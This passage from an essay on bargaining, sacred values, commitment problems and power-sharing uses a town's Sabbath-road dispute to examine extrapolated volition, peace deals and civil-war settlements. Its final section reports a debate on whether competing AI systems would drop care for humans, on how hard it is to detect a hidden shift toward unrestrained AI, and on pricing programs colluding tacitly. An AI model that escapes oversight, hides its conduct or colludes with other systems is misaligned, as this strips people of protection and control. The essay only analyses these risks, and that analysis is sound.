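Yudkowsky thought the AI should probably give civilisation emergency first aid, and perhaps set a few background rules simple enough for everyone to learn, without optimising the details of people's lives. He never intended it to settle every local quarrel. Even if extrapolation worked exactly as he hoped, the town council might still have to decide when to close the road.

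### Mixed proposals

Some proposals combine extrapolation with bargaining or fixed rules. One is to extrapolate each community's wishes separately and settle the differences between the results by bargaining. The religious residents' wishes would then develop within their own tradition, which answers some of the believer's worries about method. Audrey Tang similarly suggests starting extrapolation from like-minded groups. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider partial moral agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a very good future, though only under the right conditions.

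The two extrapolated communities would still need a disagreement point, and someone would have to decide which one a religious teenager with doubts belongs to. The communities might also have moved further apart. Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV*, a post on LessWrong, that the more an AI extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it is to make those wishes cohere. A commenter replied that it would be better to find humanity's shared wishes first and then extrapolate them. In the town, that might mean starting from the safer crossing that both groups already want. This is cautious, but it would miss any agreement that people could reach only through reflection.

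Sołoducha (2022), in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*, proposed a "clustered" version of extrapolated volition for self-driving cars. He worried that people wouldn't trust a machine that merely copied the majority, or one whose designers had imposed a universal morality. The Moral Machine website asked people whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash, and collected 39.61 million decisions. Researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. All three favoured saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though this last preference was weaker in the East. Sołoducha would use such patterns to guide machines, so a car could follow shared preferences everywhere and regional ones where the clusters differ.

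This is a practical way to handle variation between regions, but it involves very little extrapolation. The website recorded quick choices by people as they are. When a correspondent asked Yudkowsky whether he meant to extend trends in people's present wishes, he answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The clusters also wouldn't help the town, because both communities live in the same country and use the same road. And a society may not want its machines to follow the most common preferences. Participants tended to favour women over men and people of higher social status, while a German ethics commission had ruled out any preference based on sex or age.

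A moral parliament could also bring the two communities' views together. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reprints Bostrom's summary of the model, which he and Toby Ord proposed in 2009. The more probable the person using the model thinks a moral theory is, the more delegates that theory gets. The two communities wouldn't agree on these probabilities, since each would give nearly all the seats to its own view. They would have to allocate seats by population or by negotiation, as Lijphart's councils do.

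They would also need a safe fallback, because Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in using a lottery. His post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests giving each person meaningful influence over whether the parliament adopts preferences that refer to her. This would help protect people from a minority that wants to torment them. The rule would do much less to settle the road dispute, because a wish to close the road refers to the drivers and a wish to open it refers to the worshippers. Both groups would have influence over both wishes, so they would still have to bargain.

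Extrapolation looks more promising as a veto. The council would make the rules, and the AI could only block those that people would deeply regret. Yudkowsky already thought distant wishes should count for more against an action than for one. A veto also copes better with disagreement about method, since the town could require the same verdict from every method that either community accepts. Suppose one method keeps faith fixed, another starts from general principles and a third starts from particular cases. If all three predict that both communities would be horrified by a plan to let guards beat Sabbath drivers, the town has good reason to drop the plan without deciding which method is right.

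Like the mutual veto on Lijphart's councils, this veto could protect whatever rule is already in force. People could also threaten to use it to win concessions. The Arbital entry tries to prevent such bargaining in the check by the project's contributors, who are weighted by how much they contributed. The AI removes from their extrapolated judgement any thought that a rejection might get them something better. No human council could do that to its members, so a town would have to limit its veto to a short list of serious harms.

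In the newest proposal, *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want every AI system to aim at competence, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints it may never trade away. Within these constraints, AI could adapt to local customs and to real conflicts between values, such as growth and conservation. They describe the constraints as part of what extrapolation requires, since nobody can "know more" without accuracy. But the constraints would also overrule extrapolation if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, because the AI would still refuse to deceive.

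The floor would also overrule many people's present values. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of those surveyed said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Critics may call the floor Western. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but they answer that each part can be tested against something other than public opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results.

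That answer is strong for traffic counts and vaccines but weaker for revelation, where the communities disagree about what exists and what counts as evidence of it. The floor may also exclude less than its supporters want. They define lawfulness as applying rules predictably and impersonally, whatever those rules contain, and a state can apply a cruel rule predictably while describing it honestly. In the town's case, the floor would stop an AI mediator from inventing traffic figures or hiding one side's objections, but it wouldn't determine when to close the road. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor with their reasons and let the affected communities challenge it, which again requires a body that both communities trust to hear them.

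### Modest extrapolation in ordinary negotiation

Institutions also depend on guesses about what people would want. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade. A negotiator for the religious quarter makes a similar guess. Her members have told her to demand a full closure, but she learns that it would delay ambulances by six minutes. She judges that they would accept an exemption if they knew this, so she offers one before she can ask them. The Habermas Machine also predicted which draft statement group members would prefer.

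Yudkowsky's short-distance rule for people helping other people is a sensible limit on such guesses. The negotiator can take the exemption back to her members, explain the six minutes and hold a vote. If they reject it, she guessed wrong, or at least has no authority to sign.

Yudkowsky thought it would be silly to argue with your own extrapolated wishes, because you would be resisting what you would otherwise have come to want. Under full extrapolation, then, a resident's protest might show only that she hadn't thought for long enough. In ordinary negotiation, her protest is evidence about whether the prediction was right, and she can vote against the deal or replace the negotiator.

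That check is weaker when the people concerned can't yet answer for themselves. Yudkowsky called parents and children a dangerous exception to his rule. The religious fifteen-year-old's parents may forbid the secular youth club because they believe she will thank them at twenty-five, while her teacher expects her to resent the ban. The town can ask her what she wants now, appoint someone independent to speak for her, and let her decide for herself at eighteen, all without knowing what she would want after a thousand years.

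## Can groups bargain over sacred things and other people's conduct?

The girl's parents may think her soul is at risk in the years before she turns eighteen. If the council offered them $500 to let her join the secular club, they would probably feel insulted, and a larger offer might insult them more. A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or other material goods. The town's earlier bargains left no room for such values, because every outcome had a number and either side could compensate the other. They also worked best if each community mainly wanted to run its own life, but many religious residents care whether their neighbours drive on the Sabbath.

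### Offers to settlers and refugees

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people react to offers for things they hold sacred. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Roughly 80 per cent of the refugees took the same view of the right of return, their claim to go back to former homes inside Israel. The researchers called these participants moral absolutists. The other participants also disliked the compromises but didn't rule out accepting them for a large enough benefit.

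Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random.

| Version | Offer to settlers | Offer to refugees |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain deal** | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states | Palestinians give up the right of return, and there are two states |
| **With money** | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | The United States and European Union also pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years |
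| **With a symbolic concession** | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them | Israel also gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Material incentives reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, but increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition among those who were. In a second experiment with the settlers, the incentive was a life free of war and terrorism, and it also backfired.

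The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, although they changed little in practice. The settlers' deal already kept refugees out of Israel, for instance, so a Palestinian renunciation would not have changed where anyone lived. The renunciation still cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. If half of them had intensely supported violence in response to the plain deal, one in five would do so after the concession. Among refugees, a symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would bring peace, so the gesture seems to have mattered for its own sake.

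The statistical evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Even then, the symbolic concession's average effect on settlers' support for violence was only borderline significant.

These results suggest that secular councillors in the town might calm the religious quarter more by saying publicly that its day of rest deserves respect than by offering each household money. Such a statement would go against Sunstein's advice to agree on the hours and say nothing about the reasons. But the people who give such acknowledgement also make a sacrifice. In a second experiment with the refugees, the symbolic concession was Israel's recognition of the historic legitimacy of the right of return. No refugees would have settled in Israel under that deal, but the researchers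 still counted the recognition as a compromise over something sacred to Israelis. A secular councillor who believes that no religion should govern a public road may similarly see a statement honouring the Sabbath as a betrayal.

Each side may also wait for the other to go first. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers in 2006 that Israel should apologise for 1948, and then the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

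### Thinking about a price

Earlier laboratory work helps explain why money offends. In Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues' *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), members of American campus political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as a house, and illegal ones, such as votes, body organs or the right to adopt a child. The illegal purchases provoked much more outrage than the ordinary ones among liberals, conservatives and socialists, but hardly any among libertarians. A community's beliefs therefore determine which trades are taboo, and secular people have taboos too. The drivers might be as offended by an offer to buy their votes as the worshippers by an offer to buy their Sabbath.

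Another 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could save a five-year-old, Johnny, with a liver transplant or spend the $1 million it would cost on other hospital needs. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' outrage averaged 1.51 if Robert decided quickly and easily to save Johnny. It averaged 3.43 if he made the same decision after long thought, although Johnny lived in both cases. When Robert instead had to choose between two dying children, readers thought better of him if he took longer to decide. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both options involve something sacred.

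A negotiator for the religious quarter could therefore lose her standing just by working out how much money quiet is worth, even if she refused the money. She has more freedom with a tragic trade-off, which sets one sacred duty against another. Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath to save a life, so an exemption for ambulances is a trade-off of this kind and involves no bribe. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, likewise found that many people facing a moral dilemma prefer a compromise that partly satisfies both values, and that their choices between such compromises are consistent.

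Presentation also matters. Tetlock (2003) reported in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Instead of paying households to tolerate cars, the council could spend the same money on a ring road to divert traffic from the quarter. Residents who later decided that the road was a disguised payment might be angrier than if the council had openly offered them money.

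### What a hypothetical offer can show

Participants in these experiments received their offers at random, so the wording must have caused the differences in their reactions. Ginges and colleagues also used issues that participants cared about. But nobody stood to gain or lose any land, and participants gave up nothing by refusing imaginary money. Refusing can even be useful, since someone who convinces the other side that she has no price may get better terms. Tetlock and colleagues themselves noted that people's actual choices may contradict what they say about infinite worth.

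The sums were also modest. A billion dollars a year came to roughly $140 per Israeli at the time. The experiments compared offering some money with offering none, so they can't show whether a much larger sum would have reduced people's anger or increased it.

In *The price of your soul*, participants could sell their signature on a document that went against their values for up to $100 of real money. Although signing didn't oblige them to do anything, most refused to sell some of their values. Many of the prices they did name were only $1. So people do give up money for such values, at least in small amounts. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) says most of the evidence comes from low-stakes settings and argues that deference to sacred values must fall as the stakes rise, because nobody can give unlimited resources to every cause.

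Studies in other countries give the backfire effect mixed support. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Fourteen per cent said Iran should never give it up, whatever the benefits. In that group, adding $40 billion or a threat of sanctions lowered approval and raised the anger that participants expected other Iranians to feel. In a parallel experiment about nuclear weapons, 13 per cent gave the absolutist answer, but neither money nor sanctions backfired. Dehghani and colleagues suggested Iranians connected energy, more than weapons, with sovereignty and religious duty. The weapons experiment had only 75 absolutists across three offers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

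In *Religion group threat and sacred values*, Sheikh and Ginges list seven studies that report the effect. Each has at least one author who also worked on the Iranian study, so a replication by unconnected researchers would add a good deal to the evidence.

People who refuse any trade over a sacred value may also be a minority, even in war. *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War* (Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 500 Gazans in January 2025, after fifteen months of fighting. Thirty per cent would not trade the right of return for peace on any terms, 20 per cent said the same of rule by sharia (Islamic law), and 15 per cent of national sovereignty. Yet 82 per cent rated sovereignty as more important than their family's safety, so most of those who would consider trading it still cared about it deeply. From their earlier work, Atran and colleagues think that even the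 right of return can stay non-negotiable in principle while leaders negotiate it in practice, perhaps through an Israeli apology, the return of a limited number of refugees and compensation for the rest.

The best evidence that bargains exist comes from Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*. In spring 2022 they asked representative samples of 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians to rank possible peace deals against the status quo. Each deal either changed or kept the status quo on each of eight issues, which gives 256 combinations. The researchers estimated that 55 of these would be better than the status quo for both peoples on average. All 55 included a largely symbolic concession, Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people.

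Cavatorta and colleagues assume that people can make trade-offs, and their averages can conceal a minority that rejects every deal. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above all the deals they saw. The eight issues left out the right of return, the value that Gazans in the later survey were most likely to hold sacred. The researchers found 23 acceptable deals for Israelis who had suffered from the conflict or knew someone who had, compared with 99 for other Israelis, and they collected these answers before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

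### The prude, the lewd and the book

The assumption that groups mainly want to govern themselves is easier to refute. Almost all the Haredim in Pew's survey wanted buses to stop on the Sabbath across the whole country, including in cities where few Haredim live. This is a meddlesome preference, meaning one about how other people live their own lives. The secular residents may have one too, if they dislike how the religious school teaches girls even though their own children don't go there.

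In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that meddlesome preferences can bring personal rights into conflict with unanimous agreement. He imagined a prude and his lewd neighbour with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt his neighbour. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more.

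| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| **Lewd man** | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads a book. The prude would rather leave it unread, so "nobody" must rank above "the prude". The lewd man would rather read it than leave it unread, so "the lewd man" must rank above "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the lewd man", so a society that respects unanimous preferences must agree with them. The ranking then runs in a circle:

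nobody > the prude > the lewd man > nobody

Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimity, and give even two people control over one private matter each. For some sets of preferences, a rule that meets the last two conditions ranks every available outcome below another.

If both men use their rights, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. They are in the same position as the two communities that broke their deal over the road, and a contract seems the obvious solution. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that people may waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to. Sen objected that somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading, and that this would intrude on both men's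 liberty.

The contract may also require someone who believes souls are at stake to commit a sin. Suppose a secular man offers to leave his car at home every Sabbath for a year if his devout neighbour drives with him once. She could prevent some fifty violations by committing one. The Talmud discusses a similar case, in which one person could remove bread from an oven on the Sabbath to save another from a graver offence. It objects to telling one person to sin for another's benefit, although later commentators allowed exceptions. She would object less to paying him not to drive, since she would be giving up money to protect something sacred. Paying him works only if he doesn't regard his freedom to drive as sacred too.

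Another way to avoid the circle is to disregard meddlesome preferences. The mathematician Julian Blau pointed out that the circle appears between two people only if each cares more about the other's private choice than about his own. Sen suggested that a person who respects other people's rights might not want all his own preferences to count. A tolerant believer can accept this, but a community that expects its neighbours to be damned will think it is being told to ignore a disaster.

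It would also lose bargaining power. In the town's original bargain, closing the road was worth 6 to the religious residents and −2 to the secular residents, while the youth centre was worth −1 to the religious residents and 5 to the secular residents. Suppose that only 2 of the 6 came from quiet and the other 4 from fewer people breaking the Sabbath, and that the religious residents objected to the centre only because they disapproved of the teenagers who would use it. If the council disregards meddlesome preferences, closing the road counts as 2 for the religious residents and −2 for the secular residents, so it has no net benefit, and no objection to the centre counts. The council builds the centre and leaves the road open. By their own values, the religious residents end up at −1, when the package deal would have given them 5.

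Counting every preference also has drawbacks, because secular residents could then demand compensation for the religious school's lessons, and a large enough majority could outweigh almost any private choice. The council could avoid the circle by protecting each person's rights even when everyone would prefer another outcome. But it would first have to decide whether driving through the quarter is a private choice, which is what the two communities disagree about.

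### Holy places

Two groups may be able to bargain even over a place sacred to both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that disputes usually involve several issues, so one side can take the contested object and give up something else. The parties can also pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Fearon accepted that states often treat an issue as indivisible, but he thought the cause usually lay in domestic politics, not in the issue itself.

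Ron Hassner argued in *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009) that holy places are different because believers see each one as a single whole with fixed boundaries and accept no substitute for it. If they believe God chose a particular hill, a new temple a mile away won't compensate them for losing it. In their view, outsiders can also defile the site by being there.

Defilement weakens the case for taking turns. Suppose two religions in the town claim the same shrine, and each values having it to itself at 10. If neither minded the other's worship there, having the shrine half the time would be worth 5 to each. If the other group's worship ruins the place, it may be worth only 1. Fearon would point out that drawing lots for the whole shrine still gives each an average of 5. There is a biblical precedent, since the Israelite tribes divided their land by lot. But the losers would have to accept permanent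 exclusion from a place they consider irreplaceable. Offering money would be no easier, because it angered absolutists in the experiments. Hassner gives a good reason to expect believers to refuse the solution that Fearon shows is possible in theory.

Groups have more room to bargain over holy places than it seems, because people decide what a holy place requires. Hassner stressed that religious leaders can change the rules about who may enter, where and when. Rabbis did this in 1967 when they barred Jews from the Temple Mount, which made it easier for Israel to leave the site's mosques under Muslim administration. Politicians cannot make such rulings, so they need help from clergy whom the faithful trust.

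Access may also be easier to share than ownership. In Cavatorta and colleagues' survey, Palestinians welcomed giving everyone an unrestricted right to visit and worship at the holy sites, and Israelis on average did not mind it. Both peoples were more divided over the capital in Jerusalem. The survey does not show how the most devout people on either side would react to seeing the other side pray there.

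Atran and colleagues quote the international relations scholar Stephen Walt, who would have the parties set aside indivisible moral questions and bargain over things they can divide. Atran and colleagues think the parties should address the moral questions first, because people who feel that the other side denies what they hold sacred may refuse to discuss territory or money at all. The experiments with symbolic concessions give this view some support. In a dispute over a shrine, each religion might acknowledge that the place is holy to the other before they discuss opening hours.

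### Civil wars with religious demands

Civil wars provide evidence about actual settlements, whereas surveys record what people say about hypothetical ones. *Fighting with Faith* (2007), by the peace researcher Isak Svensson, examined pairs of governments and rebel groups in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Pairs were significantly less likely to reach a negotiated settlement if either side had made explicitly religious demands, such as rule by religious law. A difference in religious tradition alone had no detectable effect.

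That result suggests that people of different faiths can bargain as well as anyone else when the dispute is about land, jobs or votes, which is encouraging for most mixed societies. Svensson argued that the failures occurred because parties who base a demand on religion come to see it as indivisible. But the data can't establish that religious demands caused the failures. Rebels may adopt religious language after talks have already broken down, or to attract money and fighters from abroad, and the most uncompromising leaders may be the most likely to use it.

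Svensson and Desirée Nilsson later assembled data on religion in armed conflicts from 1975 to 2015 and found that conflicts over Islamist demands had become more common, but that the increase varied by the kind of Islamist demand. "Religious demand" therefore covers both a rebel group's demand for religious courts in one province and a movement's rejection of national borders. In a 2021 study, they found that civil wars with Islamist rebels were more likely than other civil wars to resume after fighting stopped.

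## Do agreements hold when one side grows stronger?

A war can resume even when both sides would gain by keeping the settlement that ended it. One cause is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that this can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other, as long as one side is about to grow stronger and nobody will be able to hold it to its promises afterwards.

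### Fearing the peace

Suppose either community in the town can call a referendum that gives the winner permanent control of the main road. The secular residents have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but will have a 30 per cent chance next year, because a large religious housing estate is about to open. Control is worth 1 a year to either community, and a campaign costs each side 1. Both communities give each year nine-tenths of the weight of the year before, so permanent control is worth 10.

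| Option for the secular residents | What they expect from it |
|---|---|
| **Call the referendum now** | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |
| **Split the road's value 65 to 35 for good** | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 |
| **Have the road to themselves this year, then renegotiate** | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |

Both communities would prefer the permanent split to a referendum. The religious residents would get 3.5 from the split, against 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a referendum this year. But once the estate opens, a referendum will be worth only 2 to the secular residents, and the religious residents can insist on terms that give them no more than that. Even a whole year of sole control wouldn't compensate the secular residents for those worse terms, so they call the referendum now.

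As Fearon put it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a future attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep such a promise. Fearon thought this made Berlin more willing to risk a war, though he doubted that it caused the war by itself.

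The speed of the change matters a great deal. If the secular residents' chance fell only from 70 to 66 per cent, a year of sole control would be just enough to keep them from calling the vote, because they would expect 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. An estate that opens in a month is therefore more dangerous to the settlement than a higher birth rate that has the same effect over thirty years, because the slower change gives the communities time to adjust their terms.

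The rising side can also give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. In the town, the religious community could transfer control of the road to a regional authority before the estate opens. It should expect the secular residents to be more suspicious of concessions that would weaken them in later bargaining. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. For the same reason, the secular residents could object much more to giving the religious community a permanent majority on the traffic committee than to closing the road for another hour.

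### How much the future has to matter

In the town's original deal over the road, each side gets 3 a week if both keep the deal, 1 if both break it, and 5 if it breaks the deal while the other keeps it. Suppose that after any breach, both sides break the deal for ever, and let *w* be the weight a community gives next week compared with this one. Keeping the deal is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

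and breaking it is worth

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Keeping it is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means that *w* must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the condition is

*w* ≥ (temptation − cooperation) / (temptation − conflict)

The weight depends on both patience and the chance that the arrangement will continue. If there is a one-in-four chance each week that it will end for some unrelated reason, even a perfectly patient community has a weight of only 0.75.

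Now suppose the religious community grows and does better in a conflict than it used to.

| Its weekly payoff from conflict | Gain from one breach | Loss in each later week | Weight it must give next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **2.5** | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **3** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With a payoff of 3 from conflict, the religious community loses nothing when cooperation ends, so nothing short of complete patience would keep it cooperating. The secular community may now want to keep the deal more than ever, but that doesn't give the religious community a reason to keep it.

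A less fair deal might still survive. Suppose the religious residents block the road all day every second Saturday, while the drivers always keep their side of the agreement. The religious residents average a payoff of 4 and the secular residents 1.5, and if both are reasonably patient, each prefers this to permanent conflict. A shift in power may therefore end fair terms without ending the peace, but a minority that signed because the terms were fair would still lose what it signed for.

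Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If each community expects the other to break the deal every week, neither gains by being the only one to keep it. Punishing every breach forever is also risky when people make errors, such as mistaking an ambulance for a car that is breaking the rules.

Repeated interaction doesn't help if one side can eliminate the other, because the victim can't retaliate later. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A town majority that could abolish the minority's seats, courts and right to protest would have a similar opportunity without killing anyone.

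### What institutions can change

A veto can make breaking the deal less tempting. Suppose the religious community gets 2.5 from conflict, but secular councillors can block the most extreme closures, so a breach is worth 3.5 instead of 5. The weight the community must give to future payoffs to keep the deal then falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If it gets 3 from conflict, however, the veto makes no difference to that weight. A veto also works only while the majority obeys it.

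An outside guarantor can punish the stronger side directly. Suppose the national government fines the religious community 1 for every week it breaks the deal. If conflict would otherwise be worth 3, the fine lowers the conflict payoff to 2 and the temptation to 4, so a weight of 0.5 is enough again. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Barbara Walter argued that former enemies need an outside guarantor most while they are disbanding their armies. She expected them to carry out a settlement if outsiders guaranteed their security during that period and the agreement guaranteed them a share of the first government. Without those guarantees, she expected them to return to war.

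Dividing the police or army between the groups can make conflict less attractive to the stronger one, because it can no longer count on winning. But each force may then be tempted to strike first. Fearon showed that no peaceful deal can be self-enforcing if the advantage of striking first is greater than what the two sides would together lose by fighting. He thought such extreme cases were rare, and found no sign that leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914.

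Citizens can also enforce a settlement without a guarantor. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Barry Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power out of self-interest when enough citizens will resist a violation together. Suppose the mayor wants to scrap the youth centre, and the secular residents would lose 3 if he did. If both communities refuse to cooperate, he has to back down, and each community loses 1 by resisting. If only the secular residents resist, he wins. He offers the religious residents a benefit of 1 to stay out.

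Helping their neighbours therefore leaves the religious residents worse off by 2, counting the benefit they turn down. They may still help if they expect to need the same protection under a secular mayor. A charter that states plainly what the mayor may not do would help everyone recognise when to resist. But if the religious community always chooses the mayor, it has little selfish reason to defend the centre. The argument that a democratic truce is stable was also weakest in this situation.

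### The record after civil wars

Civil wars are a severe test of these devices. *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. It found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement included more types of power-sharing, which could be political, territorial, military or economic. However, 37 of the 38 settlements had some form of power-sharing, so the study provides very little evidence about how peace fares without any.

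*Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* found that peace was also more likely to last when the parties fully carried out a promise to share or divide military power. It covers only 16 agreements, and the causation could run the other way. Enemies who already trust each other find it easier to merge their armies, and a new outbreak of fighting will usually stop a merger.

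The timing of the guarantees seems to matter. In *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* (2020), Chelsea Johnson pointed out that a government never fully disarms and usually has an advantage in the first election. Rebels lose bargaining power with every weapon they hand over, so those who expect to lose the election do best to quit the agreement early. Their position is much like that of the secular residents before the new estate opens.

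Johnson examined 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. Fighting was significantly more likely to end when the agreement included lasting constitutional guarantees, such as a minority veto. Temporary coalitions and merged armies did not seem to keep rebels committed after the transition. Among the 16 African settlements she lists from 1990 to 2005, conflict ended for at least five years after all eight with constitutional reforms and after none of the eight with only a transitional government.

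The constitutions don't account for all of that difference. Angola's 2002 agreement is among the successes, but by then the army had killed the rebels' leader and largely beaten them. In *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) found that the outcome of a war helps determine whether a country adopts power-sharing, and that power-sharing doesn't prevent the conflict from recurring. This seriously challenges the optimistic studies, since a settlement may last mainly because one side could no longer fight.

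Another test of power-sharing is whether democracy survives. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) studied the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 broke down. It combined 19 features of political systems into three measures.

| Kind of power-sharing | Examples | After recent civil conflict | Without recent civil conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inclusive** | Reserved offices, minority vetoes | Helps democracy survive | No systematic effect |
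| **Dispersive** | Federalism, regional autonomy | Makes breakdown more likely | No systematic effect |
| **Constraining** | Independent courts, civilian control of the army, religious freedom | Helps democracy survive | Helps democracy survive |

Graham and colleagues looked at whether democracies survived after adopting these institutions, which makes it less likely that their results only reflect a tendency of stable democracies to share more power. The results also held under several statistical checks. Still, 37 breakdowns are not many for separating the effects of three kinds of institution in different settings, and rulers who tolerate independent courts may be less inclined to seize power anyway.

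The result for regional autonomy seems to weaken the case for separation. But Johnson notes that many other studies find territorial power-sharing to be the most durable way to end violence between groups. Both findings could be right, since a region might stay peaceful under a local strongman who ends free elections. For the town, the strongest lesson is to pair Lijphart's shared executive and vetoes with courts and police that neither community controls.

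The more recent *Peace for Our Time* argues that power-sharing reduces violence only among the few groups that sign an agreement, while excluded groups and disappointed factions may keep fighting. A council that shares power between the established leaders of two communities should therefore expect trouble from the people those leaders don't represent. Fontana and colleagues (2020) repeated an influential analysis by Hartzell and Hoddie with new data and found that commissions, which earlier research had overlooked, were important in the long term.

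### Competition among AI systems

In their 2025 conversation, plex and Audrey Tang disagreed about whether any decentralised arrangement could survive advanced AI. plex argued that a more capable system can see further ahead and use its advantage to gain more, and that systems that spend resources on looking after people would gradually lose to systems that don't. plex illustrated this with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AI Minds run enormous ships with human inhabitants. If the Minds were competing for power and each ship had to carry 100,000 people, they would provide whatever version of human life satisfied the rule using the fewest resources.

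plex concluded that a strong system at the top would have to protect agreed values and punish anyone who broke ranks. Tang accepted that a peaceful community with no way to punish an aggressor would lose. She wanted to build the protection from below, beginning with communities that have good defences. Each would have AI stewards that cared only about that community, and common norms would spread from these communities to the larger powers. If people knew that limited, steerable AI was also more profitable, she thought, building the unlimited kind would come to seem as irresponsible as making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer.

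plex thought that unlimited systems would be far more profitable. Companies had given up Freon because they had reasonably good replacements at little cost, plex said, and nobody had ever held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. Tang answered that the replacements were underdeveloped when countries agreed to phase out Freon under the Montreal Protocol, and that the deadline forced companies to invest in them. She expected most AI makers at least to pay lip service to limiting the harm they cause. plex replied that lip service wouldn't stop someone from building an unlimited system that could outcompete the limited ones.

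Tang is more convincing about replacements, because a firm rule can make restraint easier over time. But the comparison with Freon is weak on what a cheat could gain. A company that secretly made Freon could earn some money, but it could not become too powerful for other countries to punish. A government or company far ahead in AI might become that powerful, so it would be more tempted to cheat and have less to fear from conflict, and it might need to succeed only once.

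Breaches are also harder to detect than Freon, which escapes into the air, where scientists can measure it. plex thought that hiding a move towards less restrained AI would be much easier than discovering it. With the town's original payoffs and a weight of 0.9 on the next round, a deal can last if others notice at least one breach in nine. If the stronger side gets 2.5 from conflict, others have to notice at least four in nine.

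Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, also doubt that competition will make AI systems cooperate. They argue that cooperation evolves when identifiable partners meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. AI systems may be anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies. Pricing programs have already learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

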